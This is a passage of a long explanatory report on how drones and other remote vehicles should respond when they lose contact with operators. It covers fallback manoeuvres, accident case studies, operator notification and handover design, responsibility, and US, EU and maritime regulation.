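Chong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Altitude Agentic Networks*, simulated a fleet of eight drones in which a building blocked tracking data from one of them. Three consecutive bad updates triggered recovery. The fleet could then change the message route, add a relay, move a drone or hand the tracking to another drone. It recovered in a median of 4.9 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds when a central controller replanned everything. Both methods completed the mission in all 50 simulated cases. A fleet with fixed backups recovered in a median of 8.2 seconds but completed only 82 per cent of its missions.

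A delivery company could use the same techniques to restore an operator's commands, though the simulation measured only whether tracking data arrived on time. If contact returned within five seconds, the drone would avoid most needless returns even with a fairly short timer. These methods won't help if a jammer blocks every radio in the area.

Reconnection can also fail for reasons nobody discovers. Defense Daily's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* reports that a Predator disappeared in September 2017 after losing its satellite link, which its crew could not re-establish for "unknown reasons".

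### Return, land or continue

When reconnection fails, the drone has to choose among actions that can each go badly wrong.

| Action | When it works well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep holding | The link is likely to return soon | The battery runs low, or other traffic approaches |
| Return to the launch point | The way back is clear and the battery is sufficient | The route crosses a building or a newly closed zone |
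| Land nearby | A suitable empty site is within reach | People or vehicles have moved onto the site |
| Continue to the destination | The route and landing site are still safe | Conditions have changed and nobody can stop the drone |
| End the flight by parachute | No controlled landing is possible | The aircraft drifts onto people or property |

Small drones often return home by default, but a straight line back may pass through something the outbound route avoided. A drone set to return at 60 metres will hit an 80-metre crane in its path unless it can detect and avoid it. The drone could instead retrace its outbound route, which was clear a few minutes earlier, but the flight would be longer and a new no-fly zone may have closed the route. A drone that receives notices only through the operator's link can't learn of the closure, so it needs a separate way to check for new zones.

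Holding preserves all the other options for a while. In the earlier battery example, the drone could hover for eight minutes and still fly 6 kilometres home with its reserve intact. A headwind of 10 m/s would cut its ground speed from 25 to 15 m/s and increase the charge needed for the return by two-thirds, reducing the longest safe hover to a little over five minutes. A fixed eight-minute timer would leave the drone short of charge in that wind, so the drone should keep recalculating how much charge it needs to get home.

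Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that an autonomous aircraft must identify possible landing sites and the people or vehicles near them, choose the site with the lowest risk, and get there safely, perhaps with a fault or in bad weather. The nearest site isn't always the safest. A prepared list of sites makes the choice easier, but it may be out of date. A car park that was empty when the list was made may hold a market by the weekend, so the drone still needs a camera or other sensor to check that the chosen site is empty.

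Parachutes also need space. The Shadow's procedure doesn't allow the parachute to open below 500 feet or above 2,000 feet. A drone that opened one at 2,000 feet and sank at 6 m/s would drift about 800 metres in an 8 m/s wind.

An aircraft that continues its task after losing its link can preserve an error that the pilot was about to correct. In June 2021, an MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, lost its downlink during take-off while its pilot was correcting a drift to the left. The software was designed to continue a take-off without the pilot once the aircraft had passed certain points. According to AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, the left turn continued uncorrected and the Reaper ran off the runway. "Continue" should therefore mean that the aircraft steers towards the approved path and corrects its own errors, not that it repeats the last command.

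Another Reaper landed normally, but its control station lost the uplink three seconds after the pilot set the throttle to idle. The aircraft switched to "high speed lost link logic", which applied its own engine settings. The US Air Force put the loss from the accident at $21.5 million. An aircraft slowing on a runway needs a different response from one climbing away, so designers have to write and test lost-link logic for each phase of flight.

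Losing satellite navigation at the same time removes most of these options. The drone can't fly home without knowing where it is, and it can't hold position reliably either. It can estimate its movement from onboard accelerometers, but small errors grow quickly:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² would make the position estimate wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Cameras that track the ground can limit this drift, though they work poorly in fog or over water. A drone with no usable position estimate may have to descend where it is, which is less likely to injure anyone if its whole route avoids crowds.

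### Why controllers need predictable aircraft

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by predicting where each one is going and giving instructions when two paths conflict. They can't instruct an aircraft that has lost its link. Sakakeeny and colleagues point out that controllers must instead move other aircraft out of its way, which requires knowing its path and having enough time to redirect them. The pilot's voice radio is also expected to run through the aircraft, so the same failure may cut off normal voice contact between pilot and controller.

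An unexpected route can be more dangerous than a slightly worse one that everybody knows. A drone might turn left to save two minutes, but a controller who expects it to continue straight may already have sent another aircraft to the left.

Sakakeeny and colleagues set out a sequence that gives controllers time to react. When the decision time runs out, the aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400, which identifies it on controllers' screens as an unmanned aircraft with a lost link. It generally continues on its current route for a set period while controllers clear the way, then begins the second part of its procedure, such as a diversion or a hold. If the link returns, the pilot and controller must still agree on how the aircraft rejoins its normal route.

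The FAA introduced code 7400 for lost links to its controllers in 2016. Until then, unmanned aircraft had used 7600, the general code for radio failure, and some continued to do so. According to the *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020) from CANSO, which represents air traffic service providers, an ICAO expert panel also agreed that a lost link should have its own code, 7400.

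The controller can't tell from the code what the aircraft will do next. Under the FAA notice, a lost-link procedure must include at least the route, altitudes, orbit points, communications arrangements and places to end the flight if recovery isn't feasible. The FAA requires controllers to have this information in its simplest form. These procedures have differed from one aircraft to another, which makes them hard to remember.

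In 2023, the American standards body RTCA published DO-400, common guidance for unmanned aircraft that lose their command and control link. According to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*, the working group based the guidance on predictability, so that other pilots and controllers could anticipate what an aircraft would do without knowing its type or operator. The guidance would become official only if the FAA adopted it.

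DO-400 prescribes roughly this sequence for an aircraft arriving at an airport: fly to the end of the last clearance, complete the standard arrival route if already on one, go to the start of the approach in the flight plan, and land. Landing is difficult without a pilot on board to see the runway. Sakakeeny and colleagues assumed that the aircraft would use the most precise category of instrument landing system, which can guide an aircraft down in zero visibility. At the Texas cargo airport they studied, only one end of one runway had this system, and regulators had certified it only for crewed aircraft.

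### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone failed to follow its lost-link procedure. The MQ-8B Fire Scout had been flying for about 75 minutes on a test from Patuxent River, Maryland, when its operators lost contact, according to FlightGlobal (2010). It should have returned to base, but it flew about 20 nautical miles (37 km) north-west and entered restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying it was about 40 miles from the city.

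The operators moved to another control station, regained the link and landed the aircraft at a nearby field. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" for the Fire Scout's failure to follow its preprogrammed procedures. It restricted the fleet's flights and developed a software fix.

The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) gives a more specific explanation. A command apparently reached the aircraft just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine and caused it to abandon the routine. The Navy doesn't mention this command in its published statements, but the explanation is plausible because software often fails when two events happen almost at once. A fault that depended on such precise timing could easily have gone unnoticed in the more than 1,000 hours the fleet had already flown.

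Engineers can look for this kind of fault in simulation by cutting and restoring the link at every step of the routine. They can also latch the routine, as they can a safety monitor, so that the delivery drone keeps following its lost-link plan until the link has worked steadily for ten seconds and the operator has explicitly cancelled the plan. Emergency commands to stop or land should still work immediately, so that an operator who regains contact for only five seconds can use them.

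The Fire Scout transmitted a code for lost communications, and Navy controllers stayed in touch with the FAA, so other aircraft could keep clear even though the Fire Scout was going the wrong way. The Register also describes a Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its lost-link procedure. Its operators couldn't regain control, and an American fighter shot it down before it crossed the border.

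### The Sydney drone show

Drones at a light show fly so close together that even a correct response to a failure can cause losses. On 25 May 2026, 89 drones came down during a display at Cockle Bay in Sydney. DroneXL (2026) reports that 83 fell into the water and six onto the boardwalk. The NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay with 11 nights* had advertised a show of 1,000 drones.

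The operator, Skymagic, blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" after take-off, which it said made the drones' positions less accurate and triggered their failsafe procedures. DroneXL explains that a show drone that can't reliably determine its position usually descends where it is, to avoid flying into other drones or the crowd.

The failure was therefore at least partly a loss of position, and Skymagic's explanation does not establish that the drones lost contact with their operator. Losing a communications link can also make a drone's position less accurate. At an earlier show in Melbourne, each drone needed corrections from a ground station to locate itself to within centimetres rather than several metres. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors to avoid each other, so losing the corrections could have caused collisions even with every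 satellite signal intact. The official investigation has yet to report whether something similar happened in Sydney. The ATSB (2026), Australia's transport safety investigator, classified the accident as involving both collision with terrain and datalink problems, and expected to publish its report in the last quarter of 2026.

Nobody was injured, which DroneXL credits to the failsafe and the distance between the drones and the spectators. But a witness told Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* (2026) that one drone fell within metres of people, so spectators may have been closer to harm than DroneXL's account suggests. The organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

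The Melbourne accident of July 2023 shows why a fleet can't always use the return-home option. Wind at more than twice the drones' published limit pushed them out of position and into each other. The pilot ordered them to hold, and the control station then lost its connection to almost 400 of the 500 drones within 20 seconds. At that moment, many were holding, some were trying to return and others were landing where they were. 427 drones ended up in the harbour. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* notes that sending the whole swarm home at once would probably have caused many collisions.

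The five delivery drones would face a smaller version of this problem if one mast failed and they all returned to the same launch pad. Their lost-link plans, set before take-off, should give them different altitudes and arrival times, because they may be unable to coordinate once the network has failed.

### Continuing the mission: DARPA's CODE trials

According to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost communications used to revert to its last programmed mission, which could not account for threats that appeared later. To make drones more capable after they lose contact, DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) developed software that lets a group of them share information and divide up the work without an operator.

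DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then denied them communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The aircraft faced a simulated air defence system but continued to search for and engage targets, including ones that appeared during the mission.

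In February 2019, six real Tigershark drones and up to 14 simulated aircraft completed four more runs, again with communications and satellite navigation unavailable. DARPA reports that they achieved their objectives. The targets and threats were virtual, and the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for.

The trials demonstrated that drones can adapt a mission without a live operator, but DARPA's accounts don't include failure rates, mistaken engagements or a comparison with the older routine. The commander also gave the aircraft much more freedom in advance than a planned return home does, approving objectives and leaving the aircraft to respond to targets that nobody had seen when the mission began. For the delivery drone, the equivalent would be permission to "deliver the parcel by any safe route", which works only if the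 software can recognise everything that makes a route unsafe, including the rescue helicopter.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made lost links routine. Both armies jam satellite navigation and the radio signals that carry drone pilots' commands and video. Jamming favours the defender, because an attacking drone flies away from its pilot and towards the enemy's jammers. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre from it, the jamming signal reaching the drone is 100 times stronger than the pilot's.

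The usual responses to a lost link, waiting for it to return or flying home, work badly under jamming. If a jammer affects everything within 2 kilometres, a drone flying at 25 m/s can cross the centre of the area in 160 seconds, while one that stops to wait for the link will stay inside until its battery runs out. If every drone returns home when it loses contact, the enemy can defeat the whole fleet with a jammer. Often the mission can succeed only if the drones continue without contact.

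Designers have therefore added cameras that estimate the drone's position from images of the ground, and software that follows a target after the pilot has selected it. The pilot can make the decision while the link still works, and the drone then completes the flight alone. If it loses contact 500 metres from the target while flying at 25 m/s, no one can call it off during the last 20 seconds. A civilian could walk up to the target in that time, and legal limits on weapons still apply when the link is down.

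Both armies also use drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming can't affect the signal in the cable, so the pilot keeps video and control until the end of the flight. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but it lets designers overcome jamming without giving the drone more authority.

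## Telling the operator afterwards and handing back control

After a drone acts without approval, the operator is mistaken about the state of the fleet until a report corrects the error, and may undo a safe manoeuvre as a result.

Suppose the delivery drone stops and hovers just outside the new no-fly zone but sends no report. The operator, who thinks it is still on its way to the customer, may send another drone through the same airspace. Or the operator may notice that the drone has stopped, assume a fault and order it to resume its route. The safety monitor would stop it again at the boundary, and after a few attempts the operator might switch the monitor off.

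Bad rules also stay in place when the drone doesn't report its decisions. If it stopped because of a notice that expired yesterday, it will probably stop there again tomorrow. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) lists what a supervisor who disagrees with a drone's decision can do: watch the drone more closely, lower its autonomy for a while, or correct the system for later missions. To do any of these, the supervisor must know what the drone decided and why.

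### Three messages

The operator needs to know at once who is steering, but can use the reasons for the drone's action only when it is out of danger. Someone reviewing the flight later needs far more detail than the operator could read at the time. The system should therefore send three separate messages.

| | Immediate notice | Short explanation | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | As the drone starts to act | Once the danger has passed | Throughout the flight, for later review |
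| Trigger | A few words | The event, with evidence the operator can check | The original notice and the result of each check |
| Time | Not needed | Time left to decide | Every event, on synchronised clocks |
| Options considered | None | Those still open | All of them, with reasons for rejection |
| Action | What the drone is doing | What it did, if the display doesn't already show it | Every command and its source |
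| Present state | Who has control | Whatever affects the decision | Position, speed, charge and link quality |
| Decision now needed | None, but a cancel button | The question, and what happens without an answer | The answer, with the times of sending and arrival |

In the running example, the closure notice arrives at 14:02:10. The drone asks for approval of a detour, gets no answer and starts to brake 19 seconds later, just before the last safe moment. The operator immediately sees:

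> **Drone 3: AUTOPILOT BRAKING.** No-fly zone ahead.

The drone comes to rest 70 metres from the boundary, and a second message appears:

> **Drone 3 is hovering outside a new no-fly zone.** Do you approve a left-hand detour (30 seconds longer)? Helicopter traffic has not been checked. The drone will return home at 14:09 if you don't answer.

The log for the same minute might contain these entries:

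| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | Drone receives closure notice; signature valid; boundary 600 m ahead; speed 25 m/s |
| 14:02:10.1 | Drone requests approval of left-hand detour; last safe moment 14:02:27.6 to turn, 14:02:29.8 to brake |
| 14:02:11.1 | Request appears at control station; operator is viewing drone 5 |
| 14:02:29.0 | No answer; options: continue (enters zone), turn (too late), brake (chosen) |
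| 14:02:33.4 | Drone hovers 70 m from boundary; charge for 20 km |
| 14:02:52.0 | Operator's approval arrives; drone rechecks route and starts detour |

The log needs entries from both the drone and the control station. Suppose the operator had pressed "approve" at 14:02:28.5 and the command had taken a second to arrive. The drone's records would show the answer arriving half a second after it began to brake, while the control station's would show that the operator answered before the drone acted.

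Reviewers can also find patterns across events in the log. If 40 of last month's 50 unapproved stops came from expired notices, the company should fix how it handles notices before it retrains its operators. This review is separate from any report the company must make to the authorities.

Agrawal and colleagues propose that the software store a rationale with each decision so that it can generate an explanation later. That rationale should consist of the data and calculations that produced the decision, because a fluent explanation can hide a mistake. Christensen and colleagues tested Semantic Lookout, a language-model system that chooses a boat's fallback manoeuvre. They found that the models sometimes recommended something sensible, such as slowing down, without having recognised the hazard, so a reviewer who read only the recommendation would miss the error.

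### How much to explain

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied how much explanation a supervisor can absorb when several drones act at once. In a first trial, 26 students watched recordings of simulated missions, and 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. They then shortened the explanations. A label beside each drone paired an event with an action, such as "mist detected" with "flying lower and slower". A larger box with more detail and camera images appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low.

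In a test of the new display, 78 crowd workers each watched one of five 90-second recordings, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two recordings, a pair of drones responded to different events at the same time. With the short text, 64 per cent of the crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent with the detailed text. The short text did not make the job feel easier; the median workload scores were 86.0 and 84.5.

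This is weak evidence for any exact amount of text. Each recording had about 16 viewers on average, so the gap amounts to two or three people, and the researchers compared different recordings rather than two versions of the same one. But the result fits the participants' most common complaint, that things were happening too fast.

Shorter text did not stop people from believing false reports. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Most of the crowd workers knew that it was tracking something, but on average they got only 23 per cent of the mission's status right, compared with 62.5 per cent in a recording where the drone was correct. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed that there was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. However, they had no comparison group without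 explanations, so the study does not show that explanations made people more likely to accept false reports.

People also checked less when there were more events. When there was one event, more than 80 per cent looked at the drone's video or wanted to, but when there were two, only about 20 per cent looked at both drones' videos.

The display omits the detailed box when the software's confidence is high, so the operator would get the least help in catching high-confidence mistakes. This happened in the recording with the short text, where one of the two detections was false. The consequences of an error are a better guide to how much evidence to show, and the researchers recommend considering both consequences and confidence.

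They also suggest a limit of four facts per explanation, because participants correctly reported about four details on average. The delivery drone's second message contains four facts: its location, the proposed detour, the missing helicopter check and the time it will go home. Four is only a rough guide, since the participants watched recordings and could not click for more information.

Another finding supports ending the message with a clear request. When a drone's return to base failed, a controller icon blinked beside the words "Needs Manual control". Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over.

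### What people wanted on the boat

In the Semantic Lookout harbour runs, Christensen and colleagues gave five people a real vessel to take over. They asked each person to imagine being in charge of ten ferries, brought them to the control desk after the boat had started its fallback manoeuvre, and interviewed them afterwards. The hazard was a diver's flag on a blue buoy, which nobody had told the participants to expect.

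All five participants took control and reached the nearest dock without a collision, but several did not understand whether the automation was steering the boat or only suggesting a path. This confusion is serious because a person who thinks the boat is waiting for permission will misjudge where it will be in ten seconds. The participants needed a display that always showed whether they or the automation had control.

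They also found the text too long to read while they had to act. The software was set to request no more than 15 words from the language model on each of three points (what was detected, why it mattered and what to do), so even about 45 words was too many. The text and camera view were on one screen and the map on another. People who watched the camera view often missed the map markers showing where and when the system had detected the hazard. They wanted the camera view to show the hazard's outline, distance and bearing, as well as the boat's predicted path.

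The sample was only five people, all from within the organisation. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. Nobody tried a version with shorter text, so the interviews show what confused people but not whether the proposed changes would fix it. The confusion about who had control is still convincing, because it arose with one boat, one hazard and a researcher sitting nearby, and an operator with five drones would have more to keep track of.

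### When to explain, and the effect on trust

There is less evidence on timing. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a driving experiment in which two-stage warnings improved situation awareness and reduced stress compared with a single warning. This supports giving the notice and the explanation separately, although a driver at the wheel is in a very different position from a drone operator.

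Their own experiment concerns how to deliver the first message. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone using screens, a vibrating vest or both. The vest indicated the direction of approaching vehicles. People rated their awareness higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone, and did not report a higher workload. But Wang and colleagues note that such self-ratings are closer to confidence than to accurate knowledge. A busy operator could learn from a vibration that drone 3 needs attention, but not the reason for the detour.

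The vehicle should tell the operator why it acted as well as what it did. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang cite research by Koo and colleagues on self-driving cars, which found that explaining why the car acted was essential for good driving performance. In their review of autonomous ships, Zhang and colleagues say that the operator should also see the alternatives. The delivery drone can give "no-fly zone ahead" as its reason and leave the alternatives until it is hovering.

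The same report may affect two operators' trust differently. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) modelled how 51 supervisors' trust responded to a robotic system's performance. It classed 59.2 per cent as "ambivalent", 32.6 per cent as "pessimistic" and 8.2 per cent as "optimistic". Presumably the pessimistic supervisors reacted more strongly to bad performance and the optimistic ones to good performance. The researchers want future systems to estimate a supervisor's trust and guide it towards an appropriate level. A report on an unapproved action should not change the facts it includes in order to guide trust, because the operator ought to trust the drone less if it stopped for no good reason.

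### Returning control without surprises

Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes a vehicle is in one control mode when it is actually in another. It is most dangerous during a handover, when both the operator and the automation may be steering, or neither may be.

In Semantic Lookout, control gradually returns to the automation if the joystick stays idle for a set time after the operator has taken over. This is useful if the link fails during a handover. But an operator who has stopped the boat and let go of the joystick may expect the boat to stay still. If the automation still has a path to follow, the boat could start moving again. The display should warn the operator before control starts to return to the automation, and a deliberate stop should stay in effect until the operator cancels it.

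Mismatched control settings can also cause trouble during a handover. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone crashed in Arizona after its pilot moved control from one console to another. AeroSafety World (2007) reports that the first console had locked up. On the second console, the lever controlling the engine's fuel was in the cut-off position, so the transfer shut off the engine. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

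The lever was in that position because the second console normally operated the camera, where the same lever adjusted the iris, according to AIN's *UA accident investigation yields safety recommendations* (2007). The checklist required the pilot to match the two consoles before switching between them, but he said he was in a hurry and did not use it. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* adds that a second person should have been at the other console to help with the checks.

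Software could have compared the levers and blocked the transfer. For the delivery drone, a safe return of control might work like this:

1. The drone continues its fallback manoeuvre, and the display shows "autopilot".
2. The operator selects the drone and asks for control.
3. The software compares the console's settings with the drone's current speed, height and heading. It blocks the transfer until they match.
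4. The operator confirms, the drone acknowledges, and the display changes to "operator".
5. If the link then fails, the autopilot resumes control, and the control station sounds an alert and changes the display.

Without the third step, a speed control still set to 25 m/s would send the hovering drone towards a boundary only 70 metres away. An on-screen control can copy the drone's current speed automatically, but the operator has to move an ordinary physical lever by hand. An emergency stop should skip the whole procedure.

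Often the operator will not need to steer. Approving the detour returns the decision to the operator but leaves the autopilot flying, so the display should show "autopilot: approved detour". If it showed only "approved", the operator might think the drone was waiting for steering commands.

### Who is responsible when there was no time to act?

Support from a machine can change how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone online. Each watched ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each one, a sound and highlighted readings signalled a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

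A simulated AI system left one, two, four or all six actions available, depending on the group. The action that would save the drone was always available in the first nine videos, but every action led to a crash in the tenth. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People with one available action felt significantly less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt less able to foresee or understand the crash, and less like they had caused it. There was no significant difference between having two, four and six actions. The groups' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly either.

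Restricting people to the correct action naturally made their decisions more accurate, and it also made them faster. But *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), which reports other results from the same experiment, found that the restriction made people feel less autonomous, and that this effect grew over time. After the first video, people with one action rated their own autonomy 0.45 points lower than people with six. After the ninth, the gap was 0.88 points. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more accurate decisions, though this could be because people who understood the task felt more in control.

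Faas and colleagues infer that designers can remove bad options without reducing the sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. In the tenth video, however, people with several actions felt more responsible than people with one for a crash that none of the actions could have prevented, so the appearance of a choice was apparently enough to increase the sense of responsibility. The group with one action had also just seen the AI system's only recommendation fail, which gave them an obvious reason to blame something other than themselves. The participants were not trained operators, and no real drone was at risk.

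How responsible people feel is therefore a poor measure of how responsible they are. According to Faas and colleagues, moral responsibility usually requires that a person contributed causally to the outcome and understood the situation well enough. An operator whose alert arrived too late to answer fails the first condition for that decision, and one who never saw the alert usually fails the second as well. The experiment limited people's choices, not their time, so it cannot show how responsible such an operator would feel.

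An operator can miss a deadline without being careless. With the illustrative response times used earlier, 26 per cent of answers would arrive too late for the delivery drone to brake on command, even if every operator was trying to answer. A fairer test is whether a competent operator with the same screen, information and other drones to supervise would probably have answered in time. The log can help answer this if it records when the request appeared and what else the operator was doing.

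An operator can still be responsible for earlier choices, such as leaving the desk without a replacement, ignoring repeated reports of a faulty rule or approving a holding area without checking it. The Predator pilot had a checklist and chose to skip it. AIN reports that Rosenker said at the time, "The pilot is still the pilot," whether at a remote console or on the flight deck. That standard is reasonable for someone who made the fatal switch, but poor for an operator whose drone acted before an answer could reach it.

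Even in the Predator case, the pilot was only one of several causes. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) named the skipped checklist and the absence of a required flight instructor as the probable cause. It also listed repeated, unresolved console lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and poor oversight by the agency that operated the drone.

Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer with too little control can become a scapegoat, and cite Madeleine Clare Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure. An operator who had no time to act should have to give an honest account of what happened, but should not be blamed for the outcome. If a company assigns one person five drones and sets a deadline that a quarter of answers will miss, it has accepted those late answers in advance. The company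 and the designers should be held responsible for what the drone does when an answer is late.

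## What regulators require

A company that has one operator supervise five drones must also meet a regulator's requirements. Rules for drones, ships and weapons differ on how many vehicles one person may supervise, what a vehicle must do by itself, whether a person must be able to override it, and which events the company must report.

### Rules in force and rules in draft

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations covers most commercial flights by small drones. The pilot must hold an FAA certificate, keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time, unless the FAA waives one of these limits. Delivery drones fly out of sight, so delivery companies depend on waivers and exemptions. According to a drone-software company cited in FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, only about 240 operators had permission to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

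The FAA (2025) proposed a new Part 108 in August 2025 to make such flights routine. Congress had given the agency 16 months from that date to finish the rule, but it missed the deadline of 7 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026). The next morning, the rule was still at the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. The final version may differ from the proposal.

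The European Union has had common drone rules since the end of 2020. They sort flights by risk into "open", "specific" and "certified" categories. The five delivery drones would usually fall into the specific category, in which a company submits a risk assessment and the national aviation authority decides what to allow.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. Under its 2025 timetable, the IMO would adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, and a mandatory one would come into force in 2032. The best-known wording comes from a 2024 draft, which Christensen and colleagues used to design their boat's fallback manoeuvre, though they warned that the wording might still change.

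### How many vehicles one person may supervise

Part 107 limits a pilot to one drone at a time. Part 108 would replace that limit with a judgement about each operation. A company would appoint flight coordinators and an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation. An FAA fact sheet describes coordinators as people who directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither job would require a pilot's certificate, but a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the particular model of drone.

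Under the proposal, one coordinator could oversee several drones. The company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, as the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*. Pilot Institute, a drone training company, adds that the manufacturer's manual would have to state the ratio of aircraft to coordinators. The proposal would also limit a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval to 100 aircraft across its whole fleet, not per coordinator.

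The words "emergency conditions" could matter more than any of these numbers. Suppose a manufacturer states a ratio of 20 drones per coordinator, based on ordinary days when requests arrive one at a time. A new no-fly zone then appears 600 metres ahead of all 20. If the coordinator reacts at once and spends 12 seconds on each request, only the first drone gets its answer in time to brake on command. The last drone waits four minutes, long enough to fly 6 kilometres.

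If every drone can brake and hover without approval, the same four minutes may only drain some battery charge and make a few parcels late. A safe ratio therefore depends on what the drones can do alone and how many are likely to need help at the same time. A manufacturer can test the first, but the second depends on where the company flies.

In Europe's specific category, the company has to make a similar case to the national authority, and no single number of aircraft applies to every operation. An authority can therefore treat five hovering drones over farmland differently from five fixed-wing aircraft over a city, but two authorities could also reach different answers about the same fleet.

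Shipping has less experience to draw on. Christensen and colleagues report that remote control centres mostly assign one operator to each vessel. They knew of no published demonstration of one person reliably supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

### What the vehicle must do by itself

Part 107 places nearly all the duties on the pilot. For example, the pilot must make sure the drone will not endanger people, aircraft or property if it goes out of control for any reason. A return-home function is one way to meet that duty, but the rule does not require it.

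Part 108 would rely much more on the aircraft. The FAA wrote in the proposal's preamble that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". According to Pilot Institute, the drone would have to stay stable in abnormal conditions such as equipment failure, and detect and avoid crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Over the most densely populated areas, it would also have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast.

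Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position could have to give way to the drone, except near airports and heliports and in the busiest controlled airspace. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objects and wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft. The FAA reopened the comment period on the subject in January 2026.

The objection is strong. Suppose the rescue helicopter's transmitter fails on the way to an accident in open country, before anyone has closed the airspace. Under the proposal, the helicopter might have to give way to a parcel drone that its crew would struggle to see. The drone's operator might not be able to help, because the control screen may not show a helicopter that isn't broadcasting.

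Companies would need reliable communications and a procedure for lost links, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Part 108 is meant to be performance-based, meaning it sets a required result and leaves much of the method to the company. That is sensible for aircraft as different as a hovering parcel drone and a 600-kilogram crop sprayer. But air traffic controllers need aircraft to behave predictably, and they won't get that if every company writes its own procedure without a common standard.

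For most classes of drone, European product rules require a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the risk to people in the air and on the ground. Drones in several classes must also warn the pilot when they are about to breach an airspace limit.

The maritime draft comes closest to addressing the problem of an operator who doesn't answer. Besides entering its predefined fallback state and notifying the operator, the ship must be able to detect whether it is still within the conditions its automation can handle. Any change to the voyage plan needs approval.

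Under the draft, a ship could slow down or hold position by itself but could not decide to sail to a different port. Cases in between are less clear. A two-minute turn to avoid a fishing boat plainly does not change the voyage plan, but passing an island on the other side probably does. For the delivery drone, the draft would permit the hover outside the no-fly zone and require approval for the detour.

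### Whether a person must be able to override it

The maritime draft has the strictest wording here too. Navigation automation must be "capable of being overridden at all times" and must "allow for control to be taken immediately". These requirements apply to the ship's equipment and don't make the operator any faster. A ship can hand over control in a tenth of a second, but the operator may need another 20 seconds to understand what is happening, and the fallback state has to keep the ship safe until then.

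Part 107 requires the pilot to be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules. In Europe's open category, which covers the lowest-risk flights, the pilot must be able to keep control of the drone except when the link fails. Some classes of drone used for riskier flights must also let the pilot end the flight independently of the automatic flight controls. This override is valuable if the autopilot is at fault, but it is drastic because the drone may come down where it is.

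European law defines an autonomous operation as one that takes place "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The delivery drone's unapproved detour would not count as autonomous under this definition if the operator could still cancel it. Official guidance also excludes flights in which only a failed link prevents the pilot from intervening. The open category doesn't allow autonomous operations, so a company that wants them has to apply for a higher category.

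Under Part 108's "simplified user interaction", the coordinator could still intervene, but would have a limited set of commands instead of full manual control. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the limits on manual control among industry's objections to the proposal.

A coordinator with 20 drones has little time to pick up a joystick and work out which way one of them is facing, and a button marked "hover" is much quicker. But a fixed menu contains only the responses that its designers thought of. If a drone is hovering beside a crane that is missing from its map, the coordinator may need to move it 10 metres to the left, and neither "return home" nor "land" would do that safely. Letting the coordinator command a short move, with the safety monitor checking the command first, would solve much of this problem without a joystick.

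### What the company must report

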